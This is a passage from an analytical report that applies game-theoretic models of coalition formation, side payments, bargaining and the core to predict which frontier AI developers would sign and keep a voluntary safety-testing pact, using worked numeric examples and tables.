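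But the high-stake developer wants to join, because its payoff would rise from 16.5 to 32.5. If the pact is open to anyone, the pair cannot refuse, so their pact is not externally stable. Once the high-stake developer joins, one of the low-stake developers leaves. The other's payoff is then only 1, so it leaves too. With nobody signed up, the two low-stake developers again have a reason to sign together, so no pact is stable under these rules. The proof that a stable cartel always exists does not apply here because it requires identical firms. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* shows more generally that when unequal countries join and leave one at a time, the process can cycle forever.

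The pair would last if it could turn the third developer away. In *Stable Coalitions*, Carraro and Marchiori (2002) study how large a coalition will be under different assumptions, including open and exclusive membership. An analyst has to find out which membership rule a proposed pact would have before predicting its members.

The prediction is firmer when there are several high-stake developers. With stakes of 3, 3 and 1, the two high-stake developers get 16.5 each if nobody signs and 21 each if they sign together. The low-stake developer gets 12.5 as an outsider and would get −3.5 if it joined, so it stays out. The pact between the two high-stake developers is both internally and externally stable, so the model predicts that they will sign it.

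Most published results on unequal countries show that differences alone do not produce large pacts. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge use payoffs equivalent to those in the example, with two types of country. Without transfers, they find at most three signatories, all of the same type, except that a pair with one country of each type can last if the higher stake is at most about 1.4 times the lower. For single-type pacts, they check only whether a member would leave, so they would count the pair of low-stake developers as stable.

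Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, assume that the damage from pollution rises faster than pollution itself. Strong differences again lead to pacts whose members are all of one type, and differences can break up an agreement that would be stable among equals. In the example, too, the full pact would be stable if all three stakes were 1, with each developer getting 4.5 whether it stayed or left, but raising one stake to 3 makes it unstable.

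Pavlova and de Zeeuw reached a different result in 2013. They let countries differ in both the damage they suffer and what they gain by polluting, and found that large coalitions can be stable without transfers. But the extra members contribute little, so the coalition grows without cutting emissions much. The AI equivalent would be a pact with many signatories for whom the standard changes almost nothing.

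### Paying developers to sign

Transfers change the prediction for stakes of 3, 1 and 1. The full pact is worth 37.5 in total. The high-stake developer would get 16.5 if it alone left, and each of the others would get 8.5 if it alone left. These payoffs from leaving add up to 33.5 across the three developers, which is 4 less than the pact is worth, so the pact can give every developer more than it would get by leaving. For example, the high-stake developer could pay each of the others 6.5, which would leave it with 19.5 and them with 9 each.

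Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge prove that this comparison is a general test. Transfers can hold a pact together if and only if its total payoff is greater than the sum of what each member would get by being the only one to leave. A stable pact must pass this test, and adding any one outsider must make it fail, since otherwise the members could pay that outsider to join. An analyst can therefore check whether a pact is stable without knowing how its members would divide the gains. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge call such a pact only "potentially" self-enforcing, because the members might still disagree about the division and never sign.

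They find that larger differences in stakes make larger pacts possible, because the high-stake member gains enough to pay several others. But the difference needed soon becomes very large. In the example, a full pact of six developers, five of them with stakes of 1, requires the sixth developer's stake to exceed about 9.2. If two of the six have high stakes, both stakes must exceed about 32.4. A second high-stake developer makes the full pact harder to sustain because either one could leave and still benefit from the large amount of testing that the other pays for.

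The paper's threshold is too low when there is one high-stake country. For a pact of four, the paper gives 3.73, but the correct threshold is about 4.24. At a stake of 4, the four members' payoffs total 98, while their payoffs from leaving total 99.5, so the pact fails the paper's test. The error does not affect the conclusion that larger differences allow larger pacts.

Transfers help much less if developers differ only in what testing costs them. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find that payments can then sustain a pact between two unequal members, but no larger one. An analyst who knows only that testing is cheaper for some companies than for others has no reason to expect payments to bring many of them in. The analyst would need to know the developers' stakes, which are harder to observe and which a developer hoping for a payment has a reason to understate.

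When developers are identical, transfers work only alongside some prior commitment, as Carraro and Siniscalco point out in the version of their paper published in 1993. In the six-developer example with three signatories, a fourth developer would lose 1.5 by joining, but the first three would gain 2.5 each, so they could easily compensate it. But each of the three would then do better by leaving, which would give it 11.5. If the three had committed themselves to staying whatever happened, they could pay all the others to join. Each newcomer would need 25.5, its payoff as a lone outsider, and the founders would keep 10.5 each, compared with 7.5 before. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise find that commitment and transfers together can lead to cooperation by all countries.

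The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 relied on payments. In Barrett's account, the United States and Russia had the breeding grounds, while Canada and Japan hunted the seals at sea, a wasteful practice that had nearly wiped them out. The treaty banned hunting at sea and required the United States and Russia to give Canada and Japan a share of the pelts, which a later version set at 15%. Barrett counts the treaty as a success, but it is a favourable case because it had only four parties and their interests obviously differed.

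### Making it costly to leave

Members that leave a pact might also have to pay a fee or suffer a loss of reputation. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* works through an example with four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. The countries join or leave one at a time, each considering only its immediate gain. When there is no penalty for leaving, the process always ends with a coalition of two of the countries that suffer from pollution. When the penalty is at least 1.424, about a tenth of the largest country's payoff, a coalition of all four is also stable.

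The larger coalition is still unlikely. It forms only if the country that does not suffer from pollution starts the process, which has a probability of about 19% in the example. Otherwise, two of the other countries form a pair and nobody joins them. An exit charge keeps members from leaving but gives outsiders no reason to sign.

The six-developer example has the same problem. An exit charge of 7.5 would stop anyone from leaving a full pact, but if three developers had signed, a fourth would still lose 1.5 by joining. A certificate that customers value encourages developers to join as well as to stay. If each signatory takes sales worth 1.5 from each outsider, as in the earlier variation, membership is worth an extra 7.5 whatever the size of the pact. The first five developers then each gain by signing, and the sixth is indifferent.

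## Predicting who signs when developers bargain over membership

With open membership, at most three of the six developers in the running example sign. But a few developers could instead draft a pact, invite only the companies they want, and close it once everyone invited has signed. Under those rules, five developers sign, and the sixth stays out because it can predict that the others will sign without it.

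### The rules of the bargaining game

Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, models such talks as a series of proposals. Applied to developers, the game has these steps:

1. One developer proposes a group that includes itself. It can propose a group of one, which means staying out of any pact.
2. The developers it has invited accept or refuse, one after another.
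3. If they all accept, the group forms and its members leave the talks. One of the remaining developers makes the next proposal.
4. If a developer refuses, the proposal lapses, and that developer makes the next proposal.
5. The talks end when every developer belongs to a group, counting those that stand alone.

Once a group has formed, it can neither admit new members nor lose any. A developer that chose to stand alone has to stay alone. Developers that never agree get nothing.

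Bloch fixes in advance how each group will divide its gains. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, let the proposer offer any division. Since a group's gains depend on which other groups form later, the offer has to include a division for every possible coalition structure. Each refusal also delays the talks, which slightly reduces everyone's gains.

The analyst solves the game backwards. In equilibrium, each developer makes its best choice at every point, given how the others will respond. Both papers also assume that developers respond only to who has already signed and what is now on offer. Otherwise, the game would have a great many equilibria with three or more players.

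Bloch shows that when the developers are identical, the analyst can usually replace the exchange of offers with a simpler game. The first developer picks the size of its group, the first developer left over picks the size of the next group, and so on. This simplification works if members of earlier groups do better than members of later ones. Otherwise, a developer might deliberately make an offer that others will refuse, hoping to end up in a later group. In the running example, the first group to form always does at least as well as the rest, so no developer has a reason to make such an offer.

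### From two developers to eight

Ray and Vohra's *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, the source of the running example, solves this game for regions that control pollution. As before, each developer gets the sum of the squared sizes of all groups, minus half the square of its own group's size. There are no transfers for now.

Two developers sign with each other, since each gets 2 in a pact and 1.5 without one. With three developers, one that stays out can predict that the other two will sign. It then gets 1 + 4 − 0.5 = 4.5, the same as in a full pact. Ray and Vohra assume that an indifferent player chooses the larger group, so all three sign.

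With four developers, the first to propose stays out because it knows the remaining three will sign with one another. Staying out gives it 1 + 9 − 0.5 = 9.5, while a full pact would give it only 8.

With five developers, the full pact is again the outcome. If one developer stayed out, one of the other four would stay out as well. The first developer would then get 1 + 1 + 9 − 0.5 = 10.5. It could get 11 by forming a pair, but a full pact gives it 12.5.

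With six developers, the first to propose knows that the other five would all sign if it stayed out. Staying out would give it 25 + 1 − 0.5 = 25.5, compared with 18 in a full pact. Each of the other five would benefit from the same 26 units of testing but pay 12.5 for its own, so it would get 13.5.

| Developers | Each gets in a full pact | The first proposer's best alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
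| 2 | 2 | 1.5, alone | Full pact |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5, alone | Full pact |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5, alone | One outside with 9.5, three inside with 5.5 each |
| 5 | 12.5 | 11, in a pair | Full pact |
| 6 | 18 | 25.5, alone | One outside with 25.5, five inside with 13.5 each |
| 7 | 24.5 | 27, in a pair | A pair with 27 each, a group of five with 16.5 each |
| 8 | 32 | 29.5, alone or in a group of three | Full pact |

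In the six-developer case, five developers sign even though they know the outsider will get almost twice as much as each of them, because none of them would gain by staying out too. When developers bargain over membership, a second developer staying out would cause the other four to split into a pact of three and one developer on its own. The second outsider would then get only 11.5, compared with 13.5 from signing. Under open membership, a developer that left a pact of five would expect the other four to stay together, which would give it 17.5.

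With seven developers, two pacts form: a pair that tests at level 2 and a group of five that tests at level 5. An analyst who looked for a single pact would miss this outcome. If the two developers in the pair acted alone instead, each would get 26.5, slightly less than in the pair, because neither would consider how its testing benefits the other.

The theory predicts only the sizes of the groups. Since the developers are identical, whichever one proposes first takes the better position.

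### A rule for any number of developers

Checking every possible grouping soon becomes impractical as the number of developers grows. Ray and Vohra found a shortcut that uses a list of the numbers of developers for which a full pact forms, starting with 1. To test a new number n, the analyst subtracts the largest number on the list that is smaller than n, then the largest number on the list that fits into the remainder, and so on until nothing is left. The numbers subtracted are the sizes of the groups that would form without a full pact, and the smallest group forms first. If a member of that smallest group would get no more than it would in a full pact, the analyst adds n to the list.

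For seven developers, the largest number already on the list is 5, so the alternative to a full pact is groups of five and two. A member of the group of two gets 27, more than the 24.5 it would get in a full pact, so 7 does not join the list. For eight, the alternative is groups of three and five. A member of the group of three gets 29.5, less than the 32 it would get in a full pact, so 8 joins the list. The next numbers are 13 and 20. The list matches the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, up to 13, but the next Fibonacci number is 21, not 20.

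Ray and Vohra proved that, if the players are patient enough, the equilibrium has exactly these group sizes. The result holds for any cost function under which members of larger groups test more and a group's total testing rises ever faster with its size. The shortcut works because a developer that does not want a full pact wants the largest possible group to form after it leaves the talks.

The same reasoning rules out some bad outcomes. Suppose the developers expected the talks to end with all six acting alone, or in two groups of three. They would all expect the same payoff, and a full pact would give each of them more, so any developer could propose one and the others would accept. A total failure to cooperate therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and any partial pact that is an equilibrium must give identical developers unequal payoffs.

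Ray and Vohra also show that when the full pact fails, the largest group contains more than half of the developers. The next largest contains more than half of the rest, and so on, so n developers form fewer than log₂ n + 1 groups. A hundred developers would form at most seven groups, and a thousand at most ten.

The second limit is on the developers' total payoff, which always exceeds what half as many developers would get in a full pact. This is a weak guarantee for six developers, since three in a full pact get only 13.5 in total. The theorem's exact bound is stricter and, with the example's costs, guarantees more than a third of the full-pact total. The six developers actually get 93, or 86% of the 108 that a full pact would give them. The lowest share in the table is 80%, for seven developers. With twelve, who form groups of one, three and eight, the share falls to 72%.

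These limits are based only on the developers' own payoffs and assume that everyone can see the full pact as an option and propose it. Ray and Vohra contrast this with a 1998 model by Dixit and Olson, in which players decide independently whether to join a single group and may fail to cooperate at all.

### Why transfers do not rescue the full pact

A full pact gives the six developers 15 more in total than a pact of five, so the five should be able to pay the sixth to join. They could do this after the sixth had committed to staying out, if the rules let them reopen the pact. Before anyone has committed, the payment doesn't work, because any of the six could be the one to stay out, and each would need 25.5 to join. That comes to 153 in total, but a full pact yields only 108.

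However the developers divided the 108, at least one would get 18 or less. That developer would refuse, become the next to propose, and then stay out and get 25.5. Ray and Vohra's theorem therefore gives the same groups whether or not members of a group can pay one another.

Within each group, free bargaining leads to an almost equal division. Suppose one developer has left and the other five are discussing a pact worth 67.5 to them. If each refusal reduces the value of any later agreement by 1%, the proposer keeps 13.61 and offers the others 13.47 each. A developer offered less would refuse, because it would then become the proposer and get 13.61, minus 1% for the delay. As the cost of delay shrinks, everyone's share approaches 13.5. When the developers are identical, bargaining therefore produces the equal division that Bloch assumes.

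### Changing who proposes after a refusal

The argument about transfers relies on the rule that a developer that refuses an offer makes the next one. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero 2021) instead picks the next proposer at random. A developer that refuses might then lose the outside position to another developer, so it is willing to accept less.

This makes a large difference in the six-developer example. Suppose that each developer still in the talks is equally likely to make the next proposal, that transfers are possible and that delay barely reduces payoffs. In one equilibrium, the first proposer offers a full pact with probability of about 64% and otherwise stays out. It gets about 23.7 either way. If it offers the full pact, it pays the others just enough to accept, leaving each with about 16.9.

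A proposer that stays out gets less than 25.5 because the remaining five no longer always sign together, but it still gets more than 18, so the full pact is not certain. Montero proves that when delay barely reduces payoffs, a full pact can be certain only if no group could expect more by forming on its own. In this example, the random draw makes full cooperation more likely, but it also lets the proposer of a full pact keep more than an equal share, even though the developers are identical.

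Montero adds that the two rules would differ little if groups had to split their gains equally. In the example, the first proposer would again stay out and the other five would sign. Transfers and the random draw help bring about the full pact only when they are combined. A random draw is also not always better for the players as a whole. In a different example, with five players, Montero finds a total payoff of 18 under a random draw and 19 when the refuser proposes next.

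In their survey, Ray and Vohra examine rules between these two. The original group sizes remain an equilibrium if a player that refuses has a better than even chance of proposing next. The same holds if the chance is smaller but the player can leave the talks at once, provided that earlier groups do strictly better than later ones. The prediction therefore depends on what a developer can do right after turning down an invitation. If it can commit at once to staying out, it is in a strong position. If it has to wait while the others make new offers, a full pact with side payments becomes more plausible.

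### Changing the payoffs

The example assumes that the cost of testing rises with the square of the testing level. If it rose with the cube, as z³/3, a full pact would form with two, four or seven developers, but not with three, five or six. Six developers would form groups of two and four. Each member of the pair would get 9.89, only slightly more than the 9.80 it would get in a full pact. If the cost rose more slowly than the square, as z^1.5/1.5, six developers would again divide into one and five.

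The size of the spillover matters less. If rivals received only a quarter of the benefit the tester receives, the groups would be the same for every number of developers from two to eight. With six developers, the outsider would get 3.0, compared with about 2.5 in a full pact, so it would gain much less by staying out.

Bloch's main application is to cartels, where the payoffs have a different form. Firms keep committing to stay out until just enough remain to make a cartel worth forming. With six firms, one stays out and the other five form the cartel, as in the testing example. But Ray and Vohra show that a full cartel forms only when there are four firms or fewer, whereas the full pact in the testing example forms again at larger numbers.

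In every version of the testing example, a group's best testing level does not depend on how much other groups test. If it did, the groups that had already formed would affect what the remaining developers wanted to do. The shortcut with the list of numbers would then no longer work, but the analyst could still solve the game backwards.

### Changing who the developers are

Differences between developers can change the outcome. In the earlier example with stakes of 3, 1 and 1, no pact was stable under open membership without transfers. If the pact instead closes after signing, the two low-stake developers sign with each other and refuse any invitation from the high-stake developer, which has the most to gain from testing.

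With transfers, the outcome depends on who moves first. If a low-stake developer does, it proposes a full pact that gives the high-stake developer about 16.5 and the other two about 10.5 each. If the high-stake developer moves first, it stays out. Either of the others could refuse its offer and make the next proposal, so they would demand slightly too much for the high-stake developer to gain from a full pact.

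Ray and Vohra give a simpler example. Players 1 and 2 can produce 3 units together, all three players can produce 4, and no other group can produce anything. If player 1 or 2 starts, those two sign and leave player 3 out. If player 3 starts, all three sign and divide the gains unequally. When players differ, an analyst who doesn't know the order of proposals may not be able to predict a single outcome. To address this, Kóczy (2009), in *Sequential coalition formation and the core in the presence of externalities*, modifies Bloch's game and looks for equilibria that stay the same whatever the order of proposals.

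An equilibrium of the simple kind may not even exist. In one of Bloch's examples, player a most wants to sign with b, b with c, and c with a. In any pair about to form, one member has a reason to wait for a better partner. The problem comes from the fixed division of gains and disappears if the players can bargain over shares. Ray and Vohra prove that their version always has an equilibrium, although proposers may have to choose at random whom to invite.

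### Using the prediction

The table doesn't justify a forecast that five frontier developers would all sign a pact and that a sixth would ruin it. Companies enter the field and merge, and people disagree about which ones count as frontier developers. The table also depends on exact comparisons between payoffs that nobody can measure exactly. With twelve developers, for example, the full pact fails because the first proposer would get 73.5 outside it and 72 inside. Ray and Vohra note the example's "seemingly odd cyclicities" and say that it does little to reveal broad patterns.

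The sixth developer's reason for staying out applies beyond this example. When testing benefits outsiders, a developer gains by committing early to stay out if the others will still sign a substantial pact without it. An analyst can check this for each developer by asking what the others would do if it were definitely unavailable. The developer has a reason to hold out if they would go ahead, but a reason to sign if they would break up into small groups, as four developers do in the example.

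This reasoning fails if outsiders lose enough from the pact, as they might in the earlier example of a certificate that customers value.

The developer also has to be able to commit itself to not signing. Ray and Vohra's example is a region that builds polluting factories that would be very expensive to replace. An AI developer might similarly sign contracts that set release dates too early for the pact's tests and impose heavy penalties for delay. A public statement that it will not sign would be a much weaker commitment, because the developer could change its mind, and the others might hold back their own signatures until it did.

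## Checking whether any division of the gains keeps everyone in

The predictions so far depend on the rules for joining. An analyst can set those rules aside and ask whether any division of the gains would keep everyone in. In the running example, a full pact gives the six developers 108 in total, or 18 each. If some division of the 108 leaves no developer or group with a reason to leave, a negotiator could propose it. Otherwise, no side payments among the six can keep them all in the pact.

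### What a group could get by leaving

The core is the set of divisions of the gains that no group could improve on by leaving. To test a division, the analyst calculates what each possible group, from one developer to five, would get outside the pact and compares this with the group's share inside. The core is empty if some group would do better outside the pact under every division.

Because of spillovers, the analyst has to assume how the remaining developers would respond if a group left, and each assumption gives a different version of the core. For the alpha core, the leavers expect the others to do whatever hurts the leavers most, which in the example means no testing. For the gamma core, they expect the others to split up and act alone, and for the delta core, they expect them to stay together. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026)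 traces the alpha assumption to Robert Aumann in 1959 and the other two to Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz in 1983.

In the running example, each leaver would get:

| Number of developers leaving together | Others stop testing (alpha) | Others split up (gamma) | Others stay together (delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

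If the others would stop testing or split up, no group could leave and still get the 18 per member that an equal division gives. The alpha and gamma cores therefore both contain the equal division, along with many unequal ones. In the gamma core, one developer's share could range from 5.5 to 40.5, so the developers could still disagree widely over how to divide the gains.

If the others would stay together, a developer that leaves alone gets 25.5. As in the bargaining game, giving all six developers that much would take 153, but only 108 is available, so the delta core is empty. Pairs would only break even by leaving, and larger groups would lose, so the problem comes entirely from developers leaving alone.

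A developer may not be sure how the others would respond if it left. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each group of leavers assign probabilities to the possible responses, which need not match what the others actually do. If a developer considers only two responses, that the other five stay together or that they all split up, it expects to gain by leaving an equal division only if it thinks the five are more than 62.5% likely to stay together. More generally, they prove that identical players have a non-empty core if lone leavers think it unlikely enough that the rest will stay together, and if they expect less coordination among the rest as the number of players grows.

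The same contrast appears in a model of competing firms in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024). The gamma core is never empty in this model, but the delta core is empty if there are very many firms, or if there are more than two and their costs are nearly equal.

### Whether the others would split up

Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, study countries that pollute one another. Like Ray and Vohra, they reject the worst-case assumption behind the alpha core. They cite a study of acid rain by Karl-Göran Mäler, who used a version of this assumption and found that the core contained every efficient outcome, so the core ruled out too little to be useful. The assumption is no more credible for developers, since even a developer acting alone does some testing.

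Chander and Tulkens use the gamma assumption instead. They prove that the gamma core is never empty if benefits rise in proportion to total effort, as in the running example. To prove it, they construct a division that no group would reject. Each country pays what it would have spent without an agreement, plus a share of the extra cost proportional to its benefit from each unit of effort.

For the three developers with stakes of 3, 1 and 1, a full pact raises the total cost of testing from 5.5 to 37.5. The high-stake developer would pay three fifths of the extra 32, and the other two would pay a fifth each. This gives the high-stake developer 21.3 and the others 8.1 each, more than the 10.5 and 4.5 they would get if a departure ended the pact. But a low-stake developer would get 8.5 by leaving if the other two kept their pact, so this division keeps everyone in only if a departure would end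 the pact. The larger side payments in the earlier example avoid this problem because they leave the low-stake developers with 9 each.

Barrett objected that the threat to split up if one country leaves is not credible. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that this depends on which country leaves. They argue that the others may reasonably carry on without a country that matters little, but do better to threaten to split up if the country matters a great deal, because the threat stops it from leaving.

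In the running example, the five developers who remain after one leaves would each lose 8 by carrying out that threat, because they get 13.5 each if they stay together and 5.5 if they split up. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the assumption by supposing that groups can merge as well as break up, and that they care about the final outcome rather than their immediate payoffs. On this view, the five might split up to bring the leaver back, after which each would get 18.

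Suppose the payoffs are annual and the leaver returns after a year. Each of the five would lose 8 that year and then gain 4.5 a year, so it would recover its loss in a little under two years. This might be worthwhile for a patient developer, but the leaver has to believe that the five will go through with it. Any of the five could also be the next to leave. With six identical developers, it is therefore more credible that the remaining five would stay together, unless the pact's terms make it lapse when a member leaves.

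### Calculating the response instead of assuming it

The remaining developers' response should follow from their own interests. In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, Ray and Vohra (1997) derive it from a model in which all players start in one negotiating room. Any group can leave for a room of its own but can never return. Players in the same room can make binding agreements with each other, taking the choices made in other rooms as given.

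The analyst starts with the case in which every player is alone, since no group can break up further, and then considers larger and larger groups. An agreement survives if no group would gain by breaking away in a move that leads to a coalition structure that itself survives. If the leavers need other groups to split up too, those groups must have their own reasons to do so. Leavers therefore cannot assume that the others, or they themselves, will stay together unless this is in the interests of those involved.

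In Ray and Vohra's example with three players, each gets 2.6 if all act alone. If one leaves the full group, that player gets 3.7 and the other two get 2.7 each. Those two stay together because they would get only 2.6 each if they split, so any player can count on getting 3.7 by leaving. The full group cannot give all three players 3.7, so it breaks up. Ray and Vohra show that the outcome is still inefficient after small changes in the payoffs.

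For six developers, the method confirms that a developer that leaves alone can expect 25.5. The other five would stay together because, as in the bargaining game, a second departure would split up the remaining four.

However, the method also allows another outcome, in which the six developers form two pacts of three. Each developer gets 13.5, and nobody gains by splitting further. A full pact would give each of them 18, but the rules do not let the two pacts merge. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that ignoring such renegotiation is a serious issue. Their method is therefore better suited to finding out whether a full pact would break up than to predicting where the breakup would stop.

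The paper also has an example in which the players share a public good and one group's contribution can completely replace another's, so only the largest group contributes. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a full agreement survives only if the number of players is 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. If there are six players, four contribute and get 2 each, while two free-ride and get 3 each. A full agreement would give everyone 2.5. A shared library of safety tests might work like this, because once some developers have built it, the others have little reason to build another. The running example differs because outsiders still do some testing of their own.

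### Letting group threats limit the bargain

These methods can leave many possible divisions. Economists often choose among them using a solution John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between two people. It maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. If they can transfer money freely and have equal bargaining power, each gets their no-agreement payoff plus half of what remains. For example, if a deal is worth 10, and without it A would get 2 and B nothing, A gets 6 and B gets 4.

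*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends this to cases where groups can leave too. Its coalitional Nash solution still subtracts each player's no-agreement payoff, but not what a group could get by leaving. A group's threat to leave only rules out the divisions that the group would reject. The solution is the remaining division with the largest product of gains. A threat therefore has no effect on the shares unless it rules out the division that would be chosen without it.

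In one of their examples, three players can share 1, and players 1 and 2 could share 0.8 without player 3. No other smaller group can produce anything, and everyone gets 0 if there is no agreement. If no group could threaten to leave, each player would get a third. But players 1 and 2 could leave and take 0.4 each, so that division fails. The pair leaves only if both members gain, so giving one of them 0.4 is enough to keep them in. The solution gives player 1 or 2 0.4 and the other two players 0.3 each.

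In the ordinary core, players 1 and 2 can threaten to leave and divide their 0.8 in any way they like, so they must get at least 0.8 between them, which leaves player 3 with at most 0.2. Vohra and Ray instead assume that a pair that left would bargain by the same rule as everyone else and split the 0.8 equally, which makes the pair's threat weaker.

Vohra and Ray derive the solution from Nash's conditions and a new condition on how the choice between two divisions may change when payoffs grow but group threats do not. They consider the new condition natural but leave readers to judge. They prove that the full group always survives if there are no spillovers, payments are possible, the full group can produce at least as much as any two separate groups combined, and the players' relative bargaining power is the same in every group. This holds even in some cases where the core is empty.

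If there are spillovers, the analyst calculates the threats to leave step by step, starting from the case where every developer acts alone, much as in the 1997 paper. It may then turn out that no division of the gains keeps every developer in.

### A public good, a research race and a cartel

Vohra and Ray apply the method to three situations, each with three players who can pay one another. The table gives payoffs for identical players. In the research race, the firms are very patient, and the two cases differ in how much the firms gain by pooling their research. The figures are comparable only within a row.

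| Situation | Equal share in a full group | Lone leaver, if the other two stay together | Each of the other two, if they stay together | Each player, if all act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 3.464 | 3.495 | 2.886 | 2.667 |
| Research race, large gain from pooling | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Research race, no gain from pooling | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Cartel | 12 | 16 | 8 | 9 |

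In the public good case, three countries control pollution, and the cost of control rises with the cube of the amount. If one country leaves, the other two stay together because each gets 2.886 instead of 2.667. Each country can therefore claim 3.495, the amount it would get by leaving. A full agreement yields only 3.464 per country, so no division meets all three claims, and only agreements between two countries survive. The result also holds if some countries can control pollution more cheaply than others, because the claims and the total change in the same proportion.

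The claims exceed the total by less than 1%. With the running example's quadratic costs, three developers are exactly indifferent between leaving and staying. An analyst could not measure testing costs precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so the model gives no firm prediction for three developers. With six developers, the claims exceed the total by more than 40%, so a small error in the payoffs would not change the conclusion.

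Even an agreement between two countries may require unequal shares. If one country does nearly five times as much pollution control as the other, the smaller contributor can demand more than half of their combined payoff. It would benefit from much of the other's work even without an agreement, so it loses less if they don't reach one.

In the research race, three identical firms compete for a prize worth 1, and consortium members pool their research. In the case with a large gain from pooling, a pair can work at a given speed for 1/32 of a lone firm's cost. No firm wants to leave alone because the other two would outcompete it. But two firms could leave together and get 0.39 each, which is more than a third of the prize. To prevent this, the consortium must give two of its members 0.39 each, so that every pair includes a firm with nothing to gain by leaving. The third member gets only about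 0.21, even though it is identical to the others.

In this case the core is empty, meaning that no division of the gains keeps all three firms in. Each pair could demand about 0.79, and meeting all three pairs' demands would take about 1.18 in total. The consortium survives in Vohra and Ray's solution only because a pair that left would have to split its gains equally. Pairs become a threat to the consortium once pooling makes their research roughly ten times cheaper than a lone firm's. If pooling brings no saving, neither a lone firm nor a pair gains by leaving, and equal shares keep everyone in.

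If one of three equal firms left a cartel and the other two kept restricting their output, the firm that left would earn 16 instead of 12. But the other two would earn only 8 each, so they would end their agreement and compete, which would earn them 9 each. The firm that left would then also earn 9, less than the 12 it earns in the cartel, so it stays.

The full cartel is less secure when the firms have different costs. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, whichever firm left, the other two would stay together. The three firms' claims add up to 121.78, but the full cartel earns only 121, so the cartel fails. The number of firms also matters, since in the 1997 paper a full cartel of equal firms survives with two, three, four or nine members, but not with five to eight.

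### Which case a testing pact resembles

A testing pact is closest to the public good case if it mainly prevents accidents that would harm the whole industry. This is the assumption in the basic running example. Outsiders then gain from the pact, the members would keep it going without them, and the developers' claims can exceed what a full pact yields.

If membership brings an advantage over outsiders, the pact is more like a research race with a large gain from pooling. In the earlier certificate example, each signatory takes sales worth 5 from each outsider. Five developers that shut out the sixth would then get 18.5 each, compared with 18 in a full pact. If groups of five were the only threat, the full pact could survive by giving two developers 18.5 each and the other four 17.75. Any group of five would then include a developer that already gets 18.5 and would gain nothing by leaving.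 A full pact may therefore need unequal terms even if the developers are identical, and those offered less may object that the terms are unfair.

Vohra and Ray model a race with a prize but no shared danger. Gan starts from the same family of patent-race models and adds a danger common to all the labs. A pact that slowed the labs down would therefore have features of both the race and the public good.

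Delays from testing can make a testing pact behave like a cartel. If the members lose enough sales to less cautious competitors, they would rather abandon the pact than keep it going after one developer leaves. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes the risk of losing sales to such competitors.

In the first example with developers A, B and C, C gets 4 by staying out and 3 by joining, because A and B still gain 1 each by testing without it. Suppose that each developer that tests also loses sales worth 1.5 to each developer that does not. If C stayed out, A and B would get -0.5 each by testing, so they would agree not to test. C would then get 0 outside the pact and 3 inside it, so it would sign.

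A smaller loss of sales has the opposite effect, giving C a stronger reason not to sign. If the loss were 0.5 instead of 1.5, A and B would still gain 0.5 each by testing without C. C would get 5 by staying out, compared with 4 when testing didn't reduce sales.

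## Checking whether a partial pact would grow or break up

In the bargaining game, a pact closes for good once everyone invited has signed, but real signatories could reopen theirs. In the six-developer example, the five signatories get 13.5 each and the outsider gets 25.5. The signatories would have a reason to reopen the pact, because a full pact would add 15 to the total.

### Buying in the last developer

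If the outsider signed, all six developers would test at level 6 and get 18 each before any payments. The outsider would lose 7.5 by signing, so each of the other five would have to pay it at least 1.5. At that minimum, the outsider would still get 25.5, and the five would keep 16.5 each, 3 more than before. The five payments together would cover about 43% of the outsider's extra testing costs.

The outsider could ask for more, because each of the five gains if it pays less than 4.5. If all six split the extra 15 equally, the outsider would end up with 28 and the others with 16 each.

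Ray and Vohra describe the same kind of deal among four regions. Three signatories could raise the outsider's payoff from 9.5 to 14 and still raise their own from 5.5 to 6 each. As in the bargaining game, the deal becomes possible only after one region has committed to standing alone.

Whether the deal follows depends on how hard it is to reverse the outsider's commitment. If reversal is too expensive, the partial pact is final. If it is moderately expensive, as when a region can add pollution controls to existing factories, renegotiation is more likely. Ray and Vohra also imagine a region declaring before an international court that it will join only if it gets more than it would alone. That commitment can be reversed without loss but still secures the region a larger share. A developer could make a similar declaration, if a court would enforce it.

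### Why nobody wants to sign first

Once developers expect signatories to pay latecomers, each would rather sign late. In the table, some of the six developers sign first, the others sign later, and each gets an equal share of the gain from completing the pact.

| Developers that sign first | Each of them, before the full pact | Each outsider, before the full pact | Each early signatory, in the full pact | Each latecomer, in the full pact |
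|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.5 | – | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 17 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 23 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 16 | 28 |

Early signatories always end up with less than 18 and latecomers with more, which undermines the pact of five. When pacts could not admit members later, a second developer that stayed out could expect only 11.5, because the remaining four would split up. If those four would instead sign and later pay both outsiders to join, the second outsider would get 23, compared with 16 as one of five signatories. The remaining developers have the same incentive to stay out, down to the last pair, who would each get 17 by signing early and 18 if all six signed together.

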